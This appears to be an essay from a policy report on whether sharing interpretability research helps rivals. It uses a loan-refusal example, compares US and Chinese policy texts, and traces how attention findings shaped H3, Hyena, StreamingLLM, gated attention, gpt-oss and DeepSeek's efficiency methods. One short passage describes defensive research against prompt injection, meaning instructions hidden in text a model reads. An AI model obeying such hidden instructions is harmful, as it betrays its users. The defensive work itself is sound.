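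### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network from an outside supplier to score loan applications, and refuses any that score below 60. The network reads the application form and three months of bank statements. Nadia's application scores 52, a loan officer confirms the refusal, and Nadia asks why.

The bank runs her application again with different entries, and the score rises to 62 when it lowers her existing debts from €14,000 to €5,000. It writes to her that the system's score decided the matter, that an officer confirmed the result without reassessing it, and that the main reason was her debt. The bank needed only the network's inputs and outputs to write this letter, which covers the AI system's role and the main element of the decision, as Article 86 requires. The letter also includes how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested in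 the Austrian case.

Now suppose a researcher has the network's weights and finds two features that are active on Nadia's application. One corresponds to heavy debt and takes 12 points off her score. The other responds to the names of shops that are common in poor districts and takes off 11. Without either feature the score would be 75, so the result is

75 − 12 − 11 = 52.

If the researcher steers the network by subtracting the district feature, the score becomes 75 − 12 = 63, and Nadia qualifies for the loan. (In a real network the effects of features rarely add up this neatly.)

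The bank's letter was true, because with less debt Nadia would have got the loan. But it left out that a guess about where she lives counted almost as much. Using that guess could be unlawful discrimination if the poor districts are also where an ethnic minority lives. The application form has no entry for the guess, so changing the entries could not have revealed it. The bank could have discovered it by replacing the shop names in her statements, but someone would have had to think of that test.

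A lender can also give the legal explanation without analysing any features. Many lenders use scorecards that add a fixed number of points for each answer. A bank can explain such a score completely, and there are no hidden features to find. Even if it used a neural network, Nadia's bank could answer her without seeing the supplier's weights.

The researcher could map every feature in the network and still be unable to tell Nadia why the bank refused her, because the network does not contain the bank's cut-off of 60 or its rules on when an officer may overrule the score. If the bank had stopped lending to people in her line of work, it would have refused her whatever the network computed. Feature-level explanations are also unstable, so a bank that took its reasons from a sparse autoencoder might give Nadia different ones after retraining the autoencoder.

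A borrower in China would have a similar claim. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The lender could send the same kind of letter as Nadia's bank.

### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground between the US and China in policy documents from both countries. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal scholars. They read each one line by line in its original language, labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy they addressed, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.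 Two of the researchers graded each topic separately and resolved disagreements by discussion, so the grades are informed judgements.

They found strong overlap on the risk they call "limited user transparency", people's lack of information about what went into a decision or about the system they are dealing with. For China, they cite the rules on recommendation algorithms and a TC260 standard that requires providers to disclose certain information about their models. For the United States, they cite the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All of this concerns disclosure to users. They found weak overlap on information disclosure as a policy, so the two countries seem to agree that users know too little but not on what anyone should have to reveal.

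Interpretability and explainability are a separate category, with moderate overlap between the Chinese and American documents. Siddiqui and colleagues define the risk in this category as opacity about a system's mechanisms "and/or" the meaning of its output, so a passage could count towards the overlap without referring to mechanisms. Chinese regulators and companies mostly used the terms to describe a problem inherent in black-box algorithms, and the company SenseTime wrote of an "interpretability risk". The American documents expressed more optimism that interpretability and explainability could help with governance. Both countries thus recognise the problem that interpretability researchers work on, but none of the passages that Siddiqui and colleagues describe commits either country to studying a model's internal computations as the solution.

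Much of the study's American evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. This affects the findings on transparency and interpretability less than others, because their American evidence is based on NIST's framework. That framework is voluntary, however, so on these topics the study compares American advice with a mixture of Chinese advice and law.

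Siddiqui and colleagues suggest reliability, robustness and adversarial testing as topics for discussions of technical standards. For Track II dialogues, they suggest newer approaches to safety, such as registering models and using AI to evaluate other AI. They do not recommend interpretability as a topic for talks. They also caution that the areas with common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

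### Whether a shared vocabulary helps scientists meet

A defender of cooperation could reply that the words are useful even if they are vague. A government scientist who wants to meet foreign counterparts has to justify the meeting to a superior, and can point to "explainability" in official documents on both sides. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have also published a technical specification on the "explainability and interpretability" of machine learning models and AI systems, and both the United States and China belong to their AI standards committee. China also has diplomatic reasons to use familiar terms. An expert quoted by China Daily presented version 2.0 of the safety framework as a response to international ideas such as "trustworthy AI".

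The same terms are used for different things. NIST uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use "interpretability" for roughly what NIST calls "explainability". In Chinese, one term, 可解释性, usually covers both. A meeting on 可解释性 could therefore be about sparse autoencoders or about letters explaining decisions to loan applicants, and delegations might arrive expecting different topics.

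This matters less for getting permission to meet. A broad term can even help there, because the participants can choose the details later. The larger limitation is that university researchers, who do most of the shared work, already collaborate without official cover. Such cover is most useful to officials and staff of government institutes, who could raise the subject in the dialogue that the two governments set up in September 2026. It does little for employees of the leading companies, because they need their employer's consent to discuss the inside of a closed model, and explainability standards don't provide that consent.

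Officials could still meet to discuss useful work that falls under both meanings of the word. In the loan example, the bank gave a lawful explanation that left out almost half of what had lowered the score, and nobody could tell from the letter. Regulators in Europe, China and the United States have reason to want tests of whether an explanation matches what the model computed. Researchers could develop such tests on small open-weight models, where they can check the results against the model's internal computation.

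## How findings about attention led to faster models

The case against sharing interpretability research rests on examples where understanding a model helped someone build a better one. The usual examples come from research on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. In one, a copying circuit that Anthropic researchers studied influenced two new model designs, H3 and Hyena. In the other, researchers noticed that models direct much of their attention to the first few words of a text, whatever those words are. Models from Alibaba and OpenAI now use related techniques.

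### What attention does and what it costs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head lets the current token collect information from earlier ones. The head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, which works like a search term; a key, which works like the label on a file; and a value, which is the content of the file. It then multiplies the current token's query q by the key k of each token it can see, and the softmax function turns the results into weights:

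wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where d is the length of the lists. The weights are always positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted in this way.

Because an attention head compares each token with all the earlier ones, a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. While writing a reply, the model also keeps the keys and values for the whole conversation in memory, since recomputing them for each new token would be very slow.

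Take a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which stores each number in 16 bits (2 bytes). For every token it keeps a key and a value in each layer, which takes

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes,

or about 0.5 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 52 GB, while the model's weights need only 14 GB. A chip with 80 GB of memory could hold the model and one such conversation, but not two. If the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, each conversation would need about 0.5 GB, and the same chip would have room for about 120 of them.

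### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that continues patterns from earlier in a text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head, in a lower layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The second head, called the induction head, attends to the token marked as following "cat" and makes that token, "sat", more likely to come next. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training.

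The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, switching off induction heads greatly reduced the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads form at the same point in training as this ability suddenly improves. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

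Nine months after the Anthropic paper, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used its ideas to improve a competitor to attention, the state space model. Such a model doesn't keep every earlier token. It keeps a summary of fixed size, x, and updates it with each new input u:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ,

where A and B are learned. The summary takes up the same memory after 100,000 tokens as after ten. But state space models were worse than transformers at predicting text, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

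The researchers gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model sees a special token followed by another token, and must repeat that second token when the special one returns. In the recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again. The researchers also trained larger models, of about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

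| Design | Induction task (% correct) | Recall task (% correct) | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | | |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text, so they built H3 to do both. One part of H3 stores the last few tokens, and another can store a token for the rest of the text. Multiplications between them act as gates. In the recall example, the first gate lets "2" into the long memory because the token before it was "a". When "a" appears again, the second gate lets "2" out.

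Fu and colleagues say they designed H3, a state space model, to solve tasks that had been proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning. The interpretability finding behind those tasks helped make this type of model more accurate, but its speed comes from not having to look back over the whole text. A version of H3 with 1.3 billion parameters and two attention layers generated up to 2.4 times as many tokens per second as a similar transformer.

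The last column of the table also suggests that the finding mattered less than it first seemed. On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity. With two attention layers in each, the gap shrank to 0.2, and both beat the transformer. An engineer who had never heard of induction heads could have got most of the benefit by adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces. The artificial tasks were also an imperfect guide, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but slightly better on real text.

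Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) went further in *Hyena Hierarchy* and removed attention. Hyena alternates between multiplications like those in H3 and long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the earlier text. The researchers write that they based their test tasks on mechanistic interpretability, and they made the tasks harder by using longer texts and more kinds of token. On a recall task with 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%.

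With 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a transformer and took 20% less computation to train (about 18% by the operation counts in the paper). It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. It was slower on short texts. All the language models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters.

Guest and Williams cited Hyena as an example when they warned that interpretability could contribute to longer context, but neither Hyena nor H3 replaced attention in leading language models. Recall remained a concern for efficient designs, and *Zoology* (2023) aimed to measure and improve it. Hyena's descendants did better in biology, where Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, can process a million letters at once.

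The broader idea of combining a few attention layers with layers that need less computation has lasted. Tri Dao, who worked on H3, developed a state space model called Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023, and they again tested it on an induction task. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models mix Mamba layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) use attention in one layer out of four and a related recurrent design in the other three. The discovery of induction heads is part of the history of these models, but it is hard to say how different they would be without it.

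### Attention sinks and endless conversations

The second example began in the summer of 2023, when Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta, was trying to make a chatbot handle conversations longer than the texts it was trained on. Xiao tried the obvious way to save memory, which is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, but the models started to produce nonsense as soon as the first few tokens were gone.

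*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that beyond the first two layers, the attention heads of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, directed much of their attention to the first token, whatever it was. The researchers called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax function, which makes each head's attention weights add up to 1. A head must therefore put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are convenient targets because every later token can attend to them.

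Discarding the first tokens does so much damage because softmax makes the attention weights add up to 100%. Suppose three recent tokens contain nothing useful to a head. Before softmax divides by the total, the first token has a score of 97 and the recent tokens have 1 each, so the first token gets 97% of the weight and the others get 1% each. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation. If the first token is removed, each recent token's weight jumps from 1% to 33%, and the head adds far more of their useless information to the computation.

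Xiao and colleagues' solution, which they called StreamingLLM, was to keep the first four tokens permanently, along with the most recent ones. When they ran Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on a long book, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. They then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks and got 5.60, which showed that the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning.

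StreamingLLM kept several models stable over 4 million tokens without retraining. It was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the only alternative of acceptable quality, which recomputed the keys and values of the recent text for every new token. It also keeps memory at the 0.5 GB calculated earlier, whereas storing a 100,000-token conversation in full would take 52 GB. However, the model can no longer use about 99% of that conversation. StreamingLLM therefore lets a chatbot keep talking indefinitely but doesn't help it answer questions about the early pages of a long contract.

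The explanation of attention sinks led directly to StreamingLLM, and companies quickly adopted it. According to Xiao's own account, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (MIT HAN Lab, August 2025), Intel added StreamingLLM to its software in October 2023, and Hugging Face and Nvidia followed within about three months.

### Gated attention and gpt-oss

Later designs give a head a way to do nothing, so that it no longer needs a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply each head's output Y by a gate:

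Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where X is the current token's activation, W is learned, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example above, the head could give each recent token a weight of 33% and set its gate to 0.03. Each token would then contribute about 1%, as it did with the sink.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in models of 1.7 and 15 billion parameters, training some of them on 3.5 trillion tokens. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the best gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A simpler gate, with one number per head, lowered perplexity to 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters. Adding 400 million parameters as extra subnetworks lowered it only to 5.964. The gates slowed the model by less than 2% and made training more stable, so the team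 could use settings at which the ordinary model failed to train.

The largest gains came on long texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, models with and without gates scored almost the same at that length (79.8 and 79.5) on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how the models represent positions. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suspect that ordinary models depend on sinks that don't adapt well to the change, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

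Alibaba uses the design in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. This is the clearest case of a technique connected with attention sinks improving the quality of large released models. But the discovery of sinks may not have contributed much to it. Engineers had used gates in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues set out to learn what gates do. They looked at sinks to explain their results.

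Their experiments also show that removing the sink accounts for only part of the benefit. In one variant, the gate could not go below 0.5, so it could never switch a head off. The first token still received 45.1% of the attention, almost as much as without a gate, but perplexity fell to 5.900, a drop nearly half as large as the best gate's.

*Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues, provides an older and stronger link. Su and colleagues trace gated attention to it. Bondarenko's team wanted to store models at lower precision, but very large activations made this difficult. The team found that these activations came from attention heads learning to do nothing, and proposed a gate as one remedy. Qiu and colleagues knew this work and call it the closest to their own.

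OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models deal with surplus attention differently. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number for each head that contributes to the sum in the softmax denominator. If that number contributed 97 in the example, the three recent tokens would get 1% each and the remaining 97% would go to no token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so this uses 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters.

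MIT HAN Lab writes that OpenAI explicitly attributes this design to StreamingLLM. The model card describes the design only as "similar to" attention sinks and to off-by-one attention, Evan Miller's proposal to add 1 to the same denominator, and cites both. The citations show that OpenAI knew the research, but not whether its engineers got the idea from it.

The new number did not get rid of sinks either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the smaller gpt-oss model still directs a lot of attention at the first token, especially in its middle layers. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the learned number has no value attached to it, so it cannot add a small constant to a head's output the way an ordinary sink can. That constant may be useful to the model.

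Two papers from 2026 complicate the idea that interpretability research informs engineering. One of them, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, examined how sinks arise in a small model from 2019 and found that setting one learned term in the queries to zero made the sink much weaker. This is mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, but it appeared after StreamingLLM, gpt-oss and gated attention were already in use, and their designers had needed only a rough explanation of sinks.

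*Heads of Security* brought knowledge about attention back into safety work. The researchers trained gates inside the attention heads to make models more resistant to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. For gpt-oss, they also had to gate the learned number that serves as the attention sink. Otherwise, a gate that treated all tokens alike would still have shifted attention between the tokens and the sink.

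### How much credit interpretability deserves

Some safety researchers have argued that work on making models transparent has produced almost no gains in capability. The argument came up in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post that presented H3 as a real example of the danger that such work could advance capabilities. Its author thought H3 and Hyena would probably not speed up AI much, but took them as evidence that understanding systems better also helps people improve them. One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, and that none of these, as far as they knew, had contributed to the best models or held up as models grew.

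That reply still holds up for H3 and Hyena, but less well for attention research as a whole, because Alibaba and OpenAI have since released models with gates or learned sinks. Potts takes the opposite view, crediting induction heads with better state space models, including H3 and a later design called Based. He writes that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Both sides have a stake in the answer. Potts wants the field to gain more people and more respect, while safety researchers who want to publish freely have a reason to think that publishing is harmless.

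Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, and the work on attention sinks is a borderline case. Xiao and colleagues plotted where attention went, proposed an explanation and tested it by swapping in line breaks, without training sparse autoencoders or tracing circuits. Their work meets the ordinary definition of interpretability because it explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. But safety was not their motive, and a government that restricted "interpretability research" would probably have let the paper through as work on efficiency. If only the mechanistic study of circuits counted, induction heads would be the main example left, and their influence on today's models is indirect.

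Engineers might also have found these improvements anyway. Researchers had noticed in 2019 that heads in BERT, an early language model, often attended to punctuation and separator marks, apparently as a way of having no effect. Miller, Bondarenko's group and a team working on image models all reached similar conclusions about surplus attention in 2023, at about the same time as Xiao. If any one of these papers had not been written, someone would probably have published the idea a few months later.

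The tests behind H3 were not entirely new either, since Fu and colleagues credit the recall task to a 2016 paper that predates the transformer. The table shows a rough grade for each link.

| Finding | What engineers built | Strength of the link | Would engineers have built it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | H3 and Hyena | Strong: the designers took test tasks from this research | Perhaps, but probably later |
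| Induction heads | Hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 | Weak: mainly through Mamba and shared tests | Very likely, since older designs also improved with some attention |
| Attention sinks | StreamingLLM | Strong: the solution follows from the explanation | Probably within months |
| Attention sinks | The learned number in gpt-oss | Moderate: OpenAI cites the work as similar | Likely, given Miller's proposal |
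| Attention sinks | Gated attention in Qwen models | Weak for the Qwen team's own work, moderate through Bondarenko and colleagues | Likely, since the team tested gates systematically |

Other engineering has saved much memory. In gpt-oss, groups of eight heads share their keys and values, and every other layer attends to only the last 128 tokens. At 16-bit precision, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up about 3.7 GB in the larger gpt-oss model, compared with 52 GB in the much smaller model in the earlier calculation. Attention sinks may have played a small part in this, because the first token is usually out of range for layers limited to 128 tokens, so their surplus attention has to go somewhere else. Most of the saving comes from sharing keys and values and storing fewer of them.

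A commenter on the forum post suggested that people first used Anthropic's exploratory study of transformers to improve capabilities because that is easier than improving safety. The commenter expected research aimed at one safety problem, such as steering a model's values, to have fewer other uses. H3 fits this pattern, but StreamingLLM doesn't, because Xiao was trying to solve an engineering problem from the start. The pattern may still help with deciding which safety research to share, but a government can't use it to predict how much a rival will learn from research that nobody labels as safety.

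Researchers in the United States published the work on induction heads and attention sinks, and Alibaba's team cited both when it studied gates. The team then published its own results, code and models, so any American developer can use the same gate. The leading American companies don't publish the designs of their closed models, so it is unknown whether they use it.

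## DeepSeek, chip export controls and the value of efficiency gains

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. Efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so if interpretability research reduces the computing power needed for training, sharing it could make the restrictions less effective. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and many of its methods, is a good test of this claim because it usually explains in its papers where an idea came from.

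### What the controls restrict

Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's most advanced processors, but they could rent them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* explains. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026. The new rule covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). It also requires licences for five more countries, CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

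Many restricted chips have reached China despite export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates their total power capacity at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and run them overseas, which would make savings in training especially useful to them.

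### Where DeepSeek's techniques came from

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes earlier research and test runs.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values that attention stores. It multiplies each token's activation by a learned matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, stores that list, and computes the keys and values from it when needed. It stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, whereas ordinary attention with the same heads would store 32,768. At 16-bit precision, a 100,000-token conversation therefore takes about 7 GB instead of 400 GB. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" presents this as a way to save memory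 and cites no research on what keys and values represent, so interpretability seems to have played no part in the design.

V3 is also a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) thought that earlier designs had too few experts. Each expert had to learn unrelated subjects, and several learned the same common knowledge. They split the experts into smaller ones and kept a few active for every token. Splitting 16 experts into 64 and choosing eight instead of two raises the number of combinations from 120 to 4.4 billion. Their 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation.

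This diagnosis is a claim about what knowledge the experts store, but Dai and colleagues introduce it without citing evidence from inside a model. Judging by the paper, they used interpretability only after building the new design, to study how specialised its experts were. Damai Dai, the lead author, had earlier helped find "knowledge neurons", which store particular facts, and that work may have influenced the diagnosis.

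Low-precision training drew even less on interpretability research. V3 does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up half as much memory as 16-bit ones. But when a group of numbers shares a scale, one very large number makes that scale coarse, and small numbers may round to zero. V3 therefore gives each group of 128 activations its own scale and keeps sensitive parts such as attention at higher precision, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and DeepSeek tested its own version on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek did not need Bondarenko's team's explanation of very large activations to limit the damage they cause.

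Sparse attention has a partial link to interpretability. In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), DeepSeek researchers plotted the attention of an ordinary model and saw that neighbouring tokens tended to get similar scores. They wrote that this inspired them to let the model select whole blocks of earlier text and skip the rest. They also chose blocks because chips read memory faster that way. V3.2-Exp, the sparse-attention model DeepSeek released that September, dropped the blocks. For each new token, a small scoring network picks 2,048 individual tokens, or about 2% of a 100,000-token conversation. The observation about neighbouring tokens contributed little to this design.

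### Engram

Engram, a memory in which a model can look up information, is the technique that draws most clearly on interpretability. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, begins with evidence that transformers waste their early layers on recognising familiar phrases. Its example comes from Patchscopes, a tool that translates activations into text. When a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its activations at the last word first represent the country. They represent a royal title by layer 4, and don't represent Diana until layer 6.

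Engram replaces this work with a table lookup. A fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into addresses in the table, and Engram retrieves the lists of numbers stored there. Because the same phrase can mean different things in different contexts, a gate compares these numbers with the model's current activation and sets how much of them to add.

Interpretability research partly motivated the work, but the basic method is much older. Researchers have predicted text from short sequences of words since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and several teams had already added tables of such sequences to transformers. Cheng and colleagues also chose the table's position by trial, testing it at each of the 12 layers of a small model in turn and finding that it worked best at layer 2.

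They then used interpretability tools to find out why Engram helped. At layer 5, the activations of the model with Engram most resembled those at about layer 12 of an ordinary model, which suggests that the table had saved the model several layers of processing. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29% of its score on a trivia test but 93% on a reading comprehension test.

Engram scored 55.9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 50.9 for an ordinary mixture of experts with the same number of parameters, 27 billion, and the same computation per token. It reached the same training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, which saves 8% of the computation. After 41,000 steps, it predicted long texts as well as the ordinary model did after 50,000, a saving of 18%. Engram could also ease a shortage of memory on AI chips, because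 models ran at most 2.8% slower with a table of 100 billion parameters stored in ordinary server memory.

### What a saving is worth in chips and weeks

If a method cuts the computation for training by a share s, N chips can do the work of N/(1 − s). A 20% saving makes 100,000 chips do the work of

100,000 / 0.8 = 125,000.

That sounds like a large gift to a country that can't buy another 25,000 chips. But efficiency also improves without any particular finding. If it grows g-fold each year, the saving is worth

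t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

years of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues estimated g in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by putting models and tests from different years on a single scale. According to a summary from their research institute, Epoch AI, each year developers need about six times less computation to reach the same capability. A 20% saving is then worth 0.223/1.792 = 0.125 years, or about six and a half weeks.

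| Saving in computation | 100,000 chips do the work of | Worth at threefold yearly progress | Worth at sixfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Engram, same training loss) | 109,000 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 18% (Engram, long texts) | 122,000 | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 20% (about what Hyena saved) | 125,000 | 11 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60% (DeepSeekMoE) | 250,000 | 44 weeks | 27 weeks |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, which is an older estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a much higher rate, with the computation needed to match an existing capability falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drove the result. If the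 sixtyfold figure were right, a 20% saving would equal less than three weeks of progress.

The saving from DeepSeekMoE, which interpretability research did not prompt, was equivalent to about half a year of efficiency progress at the usual rate. Engram's general saving was equivalent to about two weeks and resulted only partly from interpretability. Ten gains as large as Engram's 8% would together more than double what a chip can do. But the usual yearly rate already includes many such gains, so a rival that missed one interpretability paper would still get most of the improvement from other sources.

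### Relative and absolute gains

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the developers with the largest budgets.

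Suppose American developers have a million chips and Chinese developers have 100,000. After both adopt a method that saves 20% of computing, their chips do the work of 1,250,000 and 125,000. The ratio is still ten to one. At sixfold yearly progress, a tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of ln 10/ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months, and the method doesn't change that.

An efficiency gain available to both sides lets the weaker side reach a fixed threshold sooner. Suppose that training a model that can help design a biological weapon takes the work of 200,000 of today's chips, and that American developers can already do it. With their stock of chips unchanged, Chinese developers would get there in about 20 weeks through ordinary progress, or about 14 weeks if they also had the new method. A government that wants time to prepare defences would lose six weeks, even though its country's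 lead would be unchanged. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to find dangerous capabilities first and to be able to use their better models for defence, though they warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker.

Their basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from a gain in efficiency, which they acknowledge is often false. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the American developers in the example were already using the new method privately, publishing it would let the Chinese developers cut the 15-month gap by about six weeks.

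Some methods help more in larger training runs, which favours the side with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives real evidence of the pattern in the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale. If a published method made American chips 25% more productive and Chinese chips only 10%, the ratio in the example would rise from 10 to 11.4, so publication would increase the American lead.

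Scarcity, however, makes efficiency gains more valuable to Chinese companies. An American company without a method that cuts computation by 20% can make up the difference by buying 25% more chips, so the method is worth what those chips would cost. A Chinese company may be unable to buy them legally at any price. Efficiency methods can also target whatever is scarcest. DeepSeek designed V3's training so that chips keep computing while they wait for data from one another, which should help most on chips with slow links, like the H800.

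### How much chips still matter

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on how much AI progress comes from chips and how much from better methods, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

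DeepSeek's figures show how accessible that amount is. A standard estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the active parameters times the number of tokens. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 30 times as large as V3's. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 100,000 H800s would finish it in about 34 days, and a 20% saving would reduce that to 27. A Chinese company with that many chips could therefore carry out such a run even without the saving, but it might lack the methods that make 10²⁶ operations enough to train a frontier model.

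That makes secret methods more valuable, but chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise treat investment in computing as a source of algorithmic progress. If so, export controls slow China's search for better methods as well as its training runs. A published finding then spares Chinese researchers the failed experiments that led to it, a benefit the table leaves out.

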